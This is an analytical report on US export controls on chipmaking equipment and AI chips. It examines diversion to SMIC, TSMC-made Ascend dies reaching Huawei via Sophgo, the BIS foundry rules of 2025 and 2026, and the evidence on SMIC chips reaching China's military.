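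Six SMIC subsidiaries received implanters, including SMIC South, which runs the 7 nm lines. The order does not list how many machines each fab received or which chips they helped make. Those details were not needed to establish a violation, because any unlicensed shipment to a listed SMIC company broke the rules. The case therefore proves that restricted equipment reached SMIC, but not how much of it went to advanced production.

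BIS might have licensed some of these sales under its case-by-case policy at the time. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained licence records from two toolmakers it did not name. BIS approved 110 of one company's 196 applications to supply SMIC between January 2021 and December 2024, and denied 22. It approved 39 of the other company's 66 and denied 5. The rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. Applied's emails suggest it feared delay as much as denial.

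### Buying through companies that were not listed

In the most serious allegation about SMIC's 7 nm lines, industry sources told CSIS that three fabs had passed stockpiled American machines to SMIC's SN2. The fabs belonged to two chipmakers, SiEn in Qingdao and Pensun (also known as Pengxinxu) in Shenzhen, and to Huawei, whose fab is in Dongguan.

SiEn and Pensun had told American suppliers that they would use the machines only for chips less advanced than 14 nm, and had denied any affiliation with Huawei. Neither was on the Entity List at the time, and the machines were not restricted across all of China. Government officials told CSIS that suppliers can often make such sales without a licence. The two companies bought more machines than they needed because they expected new controls, and they had too few customers to use them all. SMIC negotiated to buy the surplus in the last quarter of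 2024 and completed the purchase in the first quarter of 2025. By the time CSIS published its account in March, its sources believed the machines were either installed at SN2 or waiting there to be installed.

If this is accurate, the transfer to SMIC almost certainly broke US law, because it needed a licence that BIS is unlikely to have granted for a 7 nm line. SiEn and Pensun may have lied to their suppliers, or they may have been sincere and sold the machines only when they could not find customers. The suppliers broke no rule in the original sales unless they knew, or had reason to know, where the machines would end up.

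Suppliers had some warning. Months after Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, *US said to weigh sanctions against Huawei's secretive Chinese semiconductor supply network*, a Bloomberg report carried by the South China Morning Post, said that Washington was considering sanctions on SiEn, Pensun and others. Most of these companies had already appeared on a list of fabs that Huawei had bought or was building. After that, a careful supplier would have questioned a customer's denial of any link to Huawei, but might not have suspected a sale to SMIC.

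CSIS did not name its sources or say how many machines changed hands, and BIS has not confirmed the transfer. BIS put SiEn and Pensun on the Entity List on 2 December 2024, while the alleged negotiations were under way, but it cited the risk that they would help Huawei, not a sale to SMIC. The account fits SMIC's position at the time. SMIC had spare lithography capacity, lacked the kinds of machine that the three fabs are said to have supplied, and planned to more than double its 7 nm output within the year.

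On 12 September 2025 BIS put two other buyers, GMC Semiconductor Technology and Jicun Semiconductor Technology, on the Entity List, accusing them of illegally acquiring American chipmaking equipment for SMIC and a Beijing affiliate, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 32 to Entity List for Diverting Items to China, Russia* (2025). To list a company, BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted against US interests, so the accusation is stronger evidence than an anonymous tip but weaker than Applied's admission. The affiliate BIS named is SMIC North, whose established lines make older chips. This case, too, shows how equipment got past SMIC's listing, but not that it reached a 7 nm line.

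### Advanced and older fabs on one site

SMIC may not have to move a machine to use it for advanced production if the wafer bridge between SMIC South and the neighbouring fab can carry advanced wafers to the machine. An inspector who checked only the machine's location would find it where the buyer had promised. McCaul's letter is the main public source for the concern that SMIC uses the bridge this way.

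The evidence that SMIC has used a wafer bridge is circumstantial. McCaul did not trace any particular machine or batch of wafers between buildings. The licence records are consistent with the theory, because BIS approved more than half of the two toolmakers' applications, but the records do not list the items. The House committee thought the approved machines were very likely not advanced ones. SMIC could still have used a wafer bridge, since ordinary etchers and cleaning machines can also process 7 nm wafers.

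Some toolmakers also sold directly to SMIC South. Between 2022 and 2024, four of the five largest toolmakers had at least one SMIC company other than the Beijing one among their top 30 Chinese customers, and those companies included SMIC South. A foreign machine on a 7 nm line may therefore have arrived before the controls, under a licence, or from a country whose rules allowed the sale, so its presence does not prove diversion.

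### The companies around Huawei

The allegation about SiEn and Pensun is part of a larger claim that Huawei directs a group of nominally independent fabs and toolmakers. These companies could buy foreign machines that Huawei and SMIC could not, at least until BIS listed them. Their links to Huawei vary in strength.

| Company | Business | Known tie | Added to the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pengxinwei (PXW) | Advanced logic chips | Shenzhen state ownership; described by the House committee as a major Huawei fab | December 2022 |
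| Pensun (Pengxinxu) | Chip fab | Shenzhen state ownership | December 2024 |
| SwaySure | Memory chips | Shenzhen state ownership | December 2024 |
| SiEn | Chip fab in Qingdao | Talks with Huawei about an investment | December 2024 |
| SiCarrier | Chipmaking machines | Shenzhen state ownership; heavy support from Huawei, according to the House committee | December 2024 |

The House Select Committee on the CCP used Chinese company records to trace the ownership of Pengxinwei, Pensun, SwaySure and SiCarrier. Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group owns all four, and Shenzhen's state-assets regulator owns the group. The same regulator holds a large stake in Honor, a phone brand that Huawei sold in 2020 to free it from US restrictions.

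These records show that the companies have the same owner, the city of Shenzhen. Pensun's denial of any affiliation with Huawei could therefore have been true of its shareholders but misleading about who guided its work. The committee's evidence that Huawei controls the companies came largely from press investigations, including a Financial Times report based on satellite images of a Huawei production line. BIS was more cautious, and the "significant risk" it cited in December 2024 is a judgement about what the companies might do for Huawei.

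Huawei's wider role in the industry is better established. It has invested in more than 60 Chinese chip companies since 2019.

SiCarrier could eventually make some diversion unnecessary by replacing foreign machines. Companies linked to it make etchers, lithography optics and the light-sensitive chemicals that coat wafers. Yu Hai is a legal representative, manager or director of all of them. One of the companies, Yuliangsheng, has built a prototype DUV machine that SMIC was testing in 2025. The committee expects SiCarrier to learn from the foreign machines in its sister companies' fabs. If it does, a lawfully purchased etcher would be useful to a competitor of its manufacturer even without leaving the fab. The committee also says that SiCarrier raised $2.8 billion for a quarter of one subsidiary, but it cites a Reuters article whose headline described the company as seeking the money.

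ASML applied for US licences in 2023 and 2024 to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of the applications involving SwaySure or SiEn when the committee examined them. ASML could still supply most equipment and services from the Netherlands without BIS approval.

### Sales that critics call loopholes

The House committee mainly examined lawful trade. It collected sales data from Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. These five companies make 80 to 85 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment by value. Their Chinese customers spent $38 billion on machines and services in the companies' 2024 financial years, 66 per cent more than in 2022. That was 39 per cent of the five companies' revenue. The share was 44 per cent for Tokyo Electron and 36 per cent for ASML and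 Applied, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

The committee also counted sales to "restricted" companies, meaning those on the Entity List, a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies or a Treasury list that limits investment, along with their known affiliates. Only the Entity List requires export licences, so a sale to a restricted company can be legal.

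| Seller | 2024 sales to companies already restricted |
|---|---|
| ASML | $2.98 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion |
| Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research together | $0.79 billion |

These sales add up to $5 billion, or about 13 per cent of the $38 billion. However, for four of the five toolmakers, companies that had been restricted by early 2025 accounted for 45 per cent of Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024. The two percentages cover different years and sets of companies, but much of the difference comes from customers that the US government restricted only after they had bought their machines.

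Lam Research is the committee's main example. In 2024 its sales to companies already on one of the lists fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion because newer customers more than made up the difference. The committee suggests that Lam "may have" redirected sales to substitutes for its restricted customers. But the figures would be the same if new fabs such as SwaySure's had been buying everything they could before the next round of controls. Either way, listing companies one at a time gave new buyers time to stockpile. McGuire (2025) argued in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that such listings cannot keep up with the speed of China's construction and the complexity of its corporate structures.

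ASML's sales show a similar response to rules based on the type of machine. Chinese orders for its NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for a pair of more advanced models that the Dutch government had restricted fell to zero. China bought 70 per cent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, up from 26 per cent two years earlier. The committee suspects that some of the 1980is have gone to advanced lines but offers no direct evidence. China was also building many 28 nm fabs that needed the same model.

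All five toolmakers told the committee they complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. Some said their Chinese sales had risen because customers elsewhere cut spending in 2023, which let them ship orders that Chinese fabs had placed in 2021 and 2022. ASML disputed the importance of its most advanced DUV machines for making chips at 3 to 5 nm, saying the yield would probably be "economically unjustifiable". The committee did not accuse any of the five of breaking the law and said it had not investigated whether they had.

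### Checking where the machines are

BIS has few people to track this much equipment. In early 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to cover all the civilian goods with military uses that it controls, according to CSIS. That February, the Justice Department disbanded a unit that prosecuted companies for export violations. BIS can send officials to check a machine in China only if the Chinese government cooperates.

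The proven cases may give a distorted picture of how equipment gets through. Investigators could reconstruct Applied's shipments from its emails, orders and shipping records because the company was American, and the settlement still came more than three years after the last shipment. Two Chinese fabs can trade a machine without leaving any record in the United States.

Toolmakers see more than officials do because their machines need regular maintenance. In ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, host Jordan Schneider questioned whether toolmakers could be unaware of what their machines were making when their engineers repaired them in the fabs. His objection is fair for machines in daily use but less persuasive for the equipment in the CSIS account, some of which SiEn and Pensun had never put into operation. The American ban on supporting advanced fabs also keeps many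 engineers out of the buildings where a diverted machine would be most likely to turn up.

The House committee wants BIS to make toolmakers sell only to the final user, inspect fabs routinely and report their shipments. It also wants some machines to carry location trackers. A tracker could have exposed a machine's move from Qingdao to Shanghai if it was switched on. It would not detect wafers crossing a bridge to a machine that stayed in place, so inspectors would also have to check what the machine was processing. Neither trackers nor inspections would have stopped Applied's implanter shipments, which went to the customer named on the order.

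## How chips made by TSMC reached Huawei

After TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020, between two and three million Ascend dies made by TSMC still reached Huawei. Reuters traced the dies to orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denies any dealings with Huawei. Huawei built many of its 2024 and 2025 AI chips from these dies, while SMIC was still struggling to produce large ones. BIS has since changed its rules for foundries twice, in January 2025 and in November 2026.

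### The Sophgo orders

Sophgo is affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines. It was not on the Entity List when it placed its orders, so TSMC could make 7 nm chips for it as long as they were not for Huawei and stayed below the US performance threshold for AI chips. Huawei's Ascend die met neither condition. The 910C contains two of these dies, each with a total processing performance of about 6,400, above the threshold of 4,800. From November 2023, TSMC would have needed a licence to send such a die to any customer in China.

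The supply came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. The die alone did not prove a breach, because it could have been delivered before the 2020 deadline, as TechInsights had concluded about a TSMC chip it found in a Huawei laptop earlier that year. But according to Reuters, the die matched a chip that Sophgo had ordered. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and notified the US Commerce Department. In November, Reuters reported, the department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips at 7 nm or finer, which explains the notices that Alibaba, Baidu and others received that month.

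Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and had sent TSMC a report of its own investigation to show this. Huawei said TSMC had made no chips for it since the 2020 rules took effect. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. The statements by TSMC and Huawei could be true if they refer only to direct sales. Sophgo's denial is harder to reconcile with Reuters' account, because a chip designer would normally know whose design it was ordering.

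In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies to the Entity List, 14 in China, including Sophgo, and two in Singapore. BIS said that the companies supplied Chinese public security bodies and "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei", as quoted in JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*. That statement is not a finding that Sophgo had passed on the dies.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more for its part. The legal maximum is twice the value of the goods, so a penalty of that size implies at least $500 million of chips. TSMC could be liable even if Sophgo had deceived it. BIS had imposed no penalty that large by February 2026, when it ranked Applied Materials' $252.5 million penalty as its second-largest ever. The largest was the $300 million that Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for selling hard drives to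 Huawei.

As TSMC told shareholders in its annual report for 2024, a foundry's place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about how customers use its chips. That limit applies after a die leaves the fab, but TSMC already knew this die's size and the process used to make it. Its original 7 nm process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a 665-square-millimetre die has room for about 60 billion. BIS had told foundries in October 2023 to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a red flag, a warning sign they must investigate, according to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Few products other than AI chips need so large a die. TSMC therefore had good reason to ask what memory would be used with it, although Sophgo could have given a false answer.

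### How many dies Huawei received

Government officials told CSIS in early 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies and that Huawei had all of them. That April, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, told Reuters that the number was nearly three million. Patel and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million. The two higher figures may draw on the same information, so their agreement is only weak evidence for them. Both are compatible with what the officials told CSIS, since "more than two million" sets no upper limit.

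Making 2.9 million Ascend dies was a small job for TSMC. At the defect density of Nvidia's first 7 nm AI chip, which measured 826 square millimetres, each wafer would yield about 39 working dies, so 2.9 million dies would take about 74,000 wafers. TSMC's first 7 nm process produced more than that in a month at its peak. At the 0.2 defects per square centimetre assumed earlier, SMIC would get 21 working dies per wafer and need about 138,000 wafers. Even with advanced capacity of 45,000 wafers a month, SMIC would have needed all of it for three months.

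The dies could have supplied almost every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs. They forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs.

| | Dies |
|---|---|
| 2024: 507,000 chips, if all were 910Bs | 507,000 |
| 2025: 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs | 1,458,000 |
| Total in finished chips | 1,965,000 |
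| Total including dies lost, if a quarter fail in packaging | 2,620,000 |

A stock of 2.9 million dies covers all of that total, and a stock of two million covers about three-quarters. These are upper limits on TSMC's share, because SMIC was making Ascend dies too. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million in 2025 alone. If it did, Huawei had far more dies than memory to go with them, and TSMC's actual share depends on which dies Huawei used first.

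Teardowns suggest that Huawei used many dies made by TSMC. One found TSMC dies in the Ascend 910C, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues thought that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without its stock of these dies. This is more plausible for 2024 than for 2025, because by their own figures SMIC was making enough dies by 2025 to replace TSMC's.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up the last of its foreign components during 2026. SMIC's dies will have stretched the supply, so some TSMC dies may have lasted beyond June. The Ascend 950, which SMIC makes on N+3, does not depend on TSMC dies.

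Huawei may also have obtained TSMC chips through companies other than Sophgo. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei continued to order from TSMC through shell companies, and that TSMC made the switches that link the chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system. They also think Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor is made on TSMC's 5 nm process, which is denser than any SMIC offers. They did not name the intermediaries, and these claims have much less public support than the account of the Ascend dies. If the claims are correct, Huawei was getting other chips from TSMC besides AI chips, which left more of SMIC's wafers for Ascends.

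### The January 2025 repair

Before 2025 a foundry relied heavily on what its customer said about a chip. BIS identified several ways for a customer to exploit this. The red flag started at 50 billion transistors, but a chip with fewer could still exceed the performance threshold. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have another company package several of them together. Some contracts barred the foundry from studying the customer's design files, and even with access, a foundry could struggle to work out how fast the finished chip would be.

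Foundries had to follow the foundry due diligence rule from 31 January 2025. Under the rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or below, or any chip with non-planar transistors such as FinFETs, is a controlled AI chip for data centres. The foundry needs a licence unless it can overcome the presumption in one of the following ways.

| Way past the presumption | What it requires | Gap it closes |
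|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | US agencies have vetted the company | A designer can misstate its own chip's performance |
| Authorised designer | Headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, no Chinese parent, and details of its chips reported to BIS | The US government cannot see who is ordering |
| Packaging by the foundry | Work done outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and a transistor count under the limit | A customer can add dies after the foundry has finished |
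| Packaging by an approved company | The same count, confirmed by a packaging firm that US agencies have vetted | The foundry cannot see what an outside packager does |

BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, and 24 approved packaging companies. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China cannot join either list, because BIS thought they might face heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

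Authorised status was meant to be temporary, for designers that BIS had not yet vetted. The foundry must report to BIS every quarter on what it makes for these designers and complete a form about each designer. The form covers, for example, whether the designer seems to be overpaying or has named a freight forwarder as the final destination. From April 2026, a designer was to keep this status only if it had applied for full approval, and then for no more than 180 days. BIS later moved the April start to 31 December 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026).

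Packaging offers a way through for everyone else, because the packager can count the transistors in the finished product. The limit is 30 billion. For packages without HBM it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS does not ask anyone to count real transistors. The packager multiplies the area of each die by the density that its process allows, then adds up the results:

transistor count = sum of (die area × process density)

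By this formula, a single Ascend die has about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. Sophgo also could not have qualified as an approved or authorised designer, so under the new rule TSMC would have needed a licence for the order regardless of what Sophgo told it. Splitting the design into three smaller dies would not have avoided this requirement, because the limit applies to the whole package.

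The 30 billion transistor limit works better for older AI chips than for newer ones. An Nvidia H100 has a die of 814 square millimetres on a 5 nm-class process, or about 112 billion transistors by the formula. Scaled down to 30 billion, it would have a total processing performance of about 4,200, just under the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia's newer B300 has more performance per transistor, partly because it can calculate with 4-bit numbers, and a version scaled down to 30 billion would reach roughly 6,900. That chip would still be controlled because it exceeds the performance threshold, but the presumption would not apply, so the foundry would again have to determine its actual performance.

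The limit also covers some chips that have nothing to do with AI. A 140-square-millimetre phone processor has about 19 billion transistors on TSMC's N5 process but about 31 billion on the newer N3P, which puts it over the limit.

These tests are designed to identify AI chips, so a customer buying for Huawei could still pass them with a small processor or a network switch. Selling such a chip to Huawei would be illegal, but the foundry would have to find the link by checking the customer. Ownership records might not reveal it. For example, a search for companies owned by Huawei would have missed Sophgo, whose known affiliation was with Bitmain.

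BIS expected the rule to produce only 375 extra licence applications a year, because foundries earn most of their revenue from designers in the exempt countries. It is less clear how firmly BIS enforced the rule, which relied on a worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls issued days earlier. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster describes continuing uncertainty about which of its elements still applied. In August 2026 a member of the House of Representatives was calling on the government to enforce the foundry checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

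### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) announced its next rule as a measure against remote access to advanced chips through foreign data centres, and the announcement did not mention foundries. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, also closed the packaging route to Chinese designers.

A foundry can no longer use a transistor count to overcome the presumption if the chip's designer is in China or has an ultimate parent headquartered there, no matter who packages the chip. The same applies to designers from Russia and other countries of concern, and to those from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. These designers can now overcome the presumption only by becoming approved or authorised, which China's designers cannot do, so they need a licence.

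According to 이, the list of countries was widened because of a scheme in which Chinese investors set up a front company in South-East Asia. The company splits an AI design into chips below the transistor limit and orders them from a Taiwanese or South Korean foundry. Blocking the whole country covers such a company even if its Chinese owners stay hidden, but also burdens genuine designers there. Small firms without approved status had been the main users of the packaging route. Samsung and five other South Korean companies are approved packagers, and 이 reports concern that they will lose business.

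A front company in Japan or Europe that conceals its Chinese parent is harder to stop. It can still use the packaging route, and until the end of December it can claim authorised status without applying for approval. After that, it would have to submit to vetting or keep its chips below the transistor limit.

TSMC immediately ordered a halt to affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to two people quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report. Under its guidance, Chinese designers can generally use only 28 and 40 nm processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC staff must also examine a customer's parent company, main shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders from Taiwan, the United States, Europe or Japan. TSMC itself said only that it would comply with the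 applicable rules.

The ban on HBM at 28 and 40 nm goes further than the presumption, which starts at 16 nm. It would make it harder to smuggle HBM in packages with throwaway processors. TSMC has not said whether that was the purpose.

Samsung also told Chinese customers that it would hold some shipments until it had licences. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that named Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's parent ByteDance as Samsung customers. Not all of their chips are affected, and neither foundry has disclosed how many it is holding back.

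### What China loses

According to a Reuters source, some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November 2026. TSMC had told customers two years earlier that it would stop making their most advanced designs. The packaging route may explain the continued access, because a design with fewer than 30 billion transistors could have qualified for it from January 2025. Reuters could not verify the terms on which TSMC was making the chips.

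If those chips did stay within the limit, they were modest. On TSMC's 7 nm process, 30 billion transistors take up about 333 square millimetres, half the area of an Ascend 910C die. An AI chip of that size, with the same performance per transistor as Huawei's, would have about a quarter of the computing power of a 910C, which has two dies. The companies that designed such chips have lost an important supplier, but China as a whole has lost less computing power than the number of chips might suggest.

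The rule changes little for Huawei on paper. TSMC was already forbidden to supply it, and the Ascend dies that came through Sophgo are nearly used up. The practical effect could be larger if Patel and colleagues are right that Huawei was still ordering switches and server processors through shell companies. Those would have looked like orders for ordinary chips from a customer with no known link to Huawei. A Chinese intermediary now cannot place such orders without a licence, so Huawei may need SMIC's wafers for the same parts.

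Other Chinese designers will also turn to SMIC, where at least 15 companies were already competing for 7 nm capacity. The extra demand from AI chips should be manageable. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, SMIC would get about 90 working dies of 333 square millimetres from each wafer, so a million dies a year would need only about 900 wafers a month, before packaging losses. The Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 need up to about 8,200 wafers a month.

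Phone chips could take up more of SMIC's capacity. Xiaomi and Oppo have been developing their own processors to depend less on Qualcomm and MediaTek, according to Patel and colleagues, and those designs now need licences. Making ten million phone processors a year would take about 2,400 SMIC wafers a month. But the two companies can avoid SMIC by buying more from Qualcomm and MediaTek, both approved designers. An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license ordinary phone chips, though waiting for licences could disrupt production.

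To move a design to SMIC, engineers have to lay out the chip again for a different process, which often takes a year or more. A design made for TSMC's 5 nm process will also be larger and less efficient on SMIC's N+3. The new competition for SMIC's capacity will do Huawei little harm as long as the government favours it in rationing that capacity. Smaller designers are more likely to run short, and some may do better at Hua Hong's new 7 nm line.

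China's negotiators did not seem to regard TSMC as the most urgent problem in 2025. Patel and colleagues noted that Beijing asked Washington to relax HBM controls but did not ask for more access to TSMC, which fits their view that memory is the tighter limit. But Chinese designers could still order from TSMC at the time, so Beijing had less reason to ask. BIS is taking comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

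## Whether SMIC's chips serve the Chinese military

Researchers at a Chinese military university have had test chips made on SMIC's processes, and SMIC has made graphics processors on older nodes for a company that supplies military aircraft and radars. No public record shows a chip from SMIC's 7 nm-class lines reaching a military user. Some probably have, because SMIC makes dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and contractors to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), advertise systems built on those chips.

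The claims about SMIC and the military vary considerably in strength. Some are documented in a contract, patent, research paper or company filing. Others are inferred from documents that support them only with a further assumption. The rest are only asserted by an official or a company.

### SMIC's ties to the armed forces

SOS International, a defence contractor in Virginia, published the best-known study of these ties in August 2020. It reported that SMIC had a continuing relationship with China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned developer of military electronics. SMIC had helped CETC test new manufacturing technologies and had used CETC's technologies in its own production, according to Whalen's *US mulls cutting trade with China's biggest semiconductor manufacturer*. The study also cited research papers in which Chinese military scientists disclosed that they had made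 chips with SMIC's technology.

CIRA, the SOS International unit that did the study, says its analysts used the company's proprietary software. Outsiders can't repeat that part of the study, but they can read the papers. The papers are the strongest part of the evidence because engineers routinely name the process they used to make a test chip and have little reason to invent it. DigiChina's *How Military-Civil Fusion Steps Up China's Semiconductor Industry* (2022) cites an analysis of papers from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). That analysis found that NUDT researchers "regularly use the SMIC process" for test chips, but it may be the SOS International study itself, in which case it adds no independent support.

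The evidence therefore shows that military researchers have used SMIC's technology, but not that SMIC knew who they were or that any of the designs went into a weapon. Foundries often put test designs from many customers on one wafer to share the cost, and a university can book its space through an intermediary. The evidence of SMIC's relationship with CETC is only second-hand. CETC also makes chipmaking equipment, so the two companies could work together on manufacturing without making anything for a weapon.

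SMIC said in 2020, "We have no relationship with the Chinese military," and added that its products were only for civilian and commercial users, NDTV reported. It also noted that BIS had once made it a "validated end-user", a status that lets approved companies receive US technology without a licence for each shipment, so US officials had once accepted it as a civilian business. But SMIC's denial conflicts with the NUDT papers, unless the company did not know about the work or does not count a military university as part of the military.

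SMIC's ownership is weaker evidence. Datang and its state-owned parent hold 13.5 per cent of SMIC, which is a documented tie to the central government but does not show military sales. CETC and China Mobile, both on US lists of Chinese military companies, together own about 10 per cent of the Big Fund, according to the corporate data company Sayari. The fund's first two phases held about 8.3 per cent of SMIC in June 2026, so the two companies' combined indirect stake is less than 1 per cent, and CETC's technical work with SMIC matters far more than its share of that stake.

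### What the US designations prove

US officials took three actions against SMIC in late 2020, each under a different legal test.

| Action | What the law required | What officials made public |
|---|---|---|
| BIS letters to suppliers, September | An "unacceptable risk" of military use or diversion to it | The conclusion, without examples |
| Defense Department list, December | A company owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the PLA or a government ministry, or owned or controlled by an entity affiliated with the defence industry | SMIC's name |
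| BIS Entity List, December | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe a company acts against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so | China's military-civil fusion doctrine and dealings with unnamed "entities of concern" |

The letters warned suppliers that equipment sold to SMIC posed an unacceptable risk of diversion to "military end use" (Taylor, 2020, *China chip giant SMIC shares sink on US export controls*). Under this test, an official has to judge how likely a machine is to serve a military purpose and how much harm would follow, but needs no past example of military use. If the possible harm is great, a small chance is enough. Uncertainty also counts against the buyer, since BIS cannot inspect a Chinese fab without Beijing's cooperation. To prove the risk was low, SMIC would have to show what all its customers do with their chips, which no foundry could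 do.

That is a reasonable test for a licensing office, which has to decide before the goods leave, but meeting it is poor evidence that anyone has diverted anything. The Entity List test requires specific facts, but those facts may also concern a risk. Officials said they had "hard evidence" about SMIC's customers but published none of it, so the claim that those customers supported the military remains an assertion.

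The Defense Department's list, which led to a ban on American investment, is based on a company's connections, so a company could qualify without selling any chips to the PLA. Sayari's *U.S. Adds SMIC and other Chinese Entities to List of Military Companies* describes SMIC's addition as one of several US moves against companies with suspected military links in the month of the listing and the month before. SMIC's link to a ministry is easy to document because the finance ministry is the largest shareholder in the Big Fund, but lawyers could dispute whether a minority stake amounts to affiliation.

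The courts have found at least one such listing inadequate. In March 2021 a federal judge suspended the ban on investment in the phone maker Xiaomi, which the department had listed under the same law. The department had relied mainly on Xiaomi's work on 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. The ruling did not assess the department's evidence on SMIC, but being listed does not by itself prove that a company has a military business.

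### Military-civil fusion

Under military-civil fusion, the Chinese government uses civilian technology for defence and moves military research into civilian use. Xi Jinping has chaired a commission that oversees the policy since 2017. *From Military Dominance to Military-Civil Fusion*, published by the Stockholm research institute ISDP, describes how China's chip industry began as a branch of the defence industry and became largely civilian. The policy has since given the party, the military and the government a more centralised way to steer civilian chip companies towards defence needs. The institute is uncertain whether this will produce lasting technical breakthroughs.

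The policy is good evidence of what Beijing wants, and it makes it more likely that the PLA would get SMIC's chips if it asked for them. But the policy applies to the whole economy, so it doesn't show whether any particular company, including SMIC, supplies the PLA.

DigiChina describes a more specific effect, in which military orders keep a weak chip company in business until it can compete commercially. Jingjia Micro, one of its examples, is also the best public link between SMIC and military equipment.

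### Older SMIC chips in military equipment

Jingjia Micro began by designing graphics processors for the military, including for radars and satellites. Chinese military drones and aircraft had relied partly on the M9, a processor that the Canadian company ATI developed in 2002. Jingjia didn't match the M9's performance until 2018. SMIC has made Jingjia's processors on its 65 nm and 28 nm processes, and DigiChina credits the two companies together with giving China a domestic replacement for the M9.

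Jingjia's military business and its use of SMIC as a foundry are both documented. Published accounts don't trace individual batches, however, so it is still an inference that any particular processor in an aircraft came from SMIC. The link casts serious doubt on SMIC's claim to have only civilian end uses, but it isn't evidence about the 7 nm-class lines, because Jingjia's chips are made on nodes far behind SMIC's best.

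### Huawei chips in military records

If the Chinese military has advanced SMIC chips, they most likely arrived inside Huawei products. Several research groups have searched the PLA's tenders, contract awards and patents for mentions of AI hardware. A tender shows that a unit wanted something and an award shows that it chose a supplier, but neither shows that the equipment arrived and works.

| Study | Sample | Finding | What it can show |
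|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 2025 | Hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records | 15 patent applications citing Ascend and 35 citing Nvidia's A100 | Research use and requests |
| Cheung and Lau, 2025 | Several hundred tenders over six months | More use of contractors that claim to use only domestic hardware | Requests and contractors' claims |
| Probasco and colleagues, 2026 | Over 9,000 requests, 2023–24 | Interest in AI across nearly every military task | Requests |
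| CSET | 2,857 contract awards, 2023–24 | About three-quarters of 338 suppliers reported no state ownership | Purchases |
| McFaul and Bresnick, 2026 | Thousands of documents over three years | Hundreds of requests for American AI hardware | Requests |
| WireScreen, 2026 | Over 3,800 records, 2019–25 | 177 records naming the A100 | Requests and purchases |

Reuters found the clearest evidence about Ascend. The 15 patent applications came over about two years from NUDT and the "Seven Sons", a group of Chinese universities with a history of defence research. They show that military-linked researchers worked with Ascend hardware or at least designed methods for it. A patent does not require a working product, and Reuters could not establish which systems had been built. Reuters also found tenders in which buyers asked for Huawei chips. Huawei declined to comment on military use.

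Sunny Cheung, who co-wrote *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), told Reuters that the PLA was turning more to contractors that claimed to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. Reuters could not confirm this independently. The trend is plausible, since Beijing was pressing companies to buy domestic technology, but the evidence for it relies on the contractors' own claims.

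One of those contractors, Shanxi 100 Trust, is a company of 266 people that won some of the PLA's largest contracts to install models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Sun, 2026) reports that the company relies mainly on Huawei's Ascend chips and Kunpeng server processors. This suggests that the systems it delivered contained Huawei chips. In February 2026, however, the PLA barred 100 Trust from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents. Sun does not say what was false, and it may have had nothing to do with the hardware.

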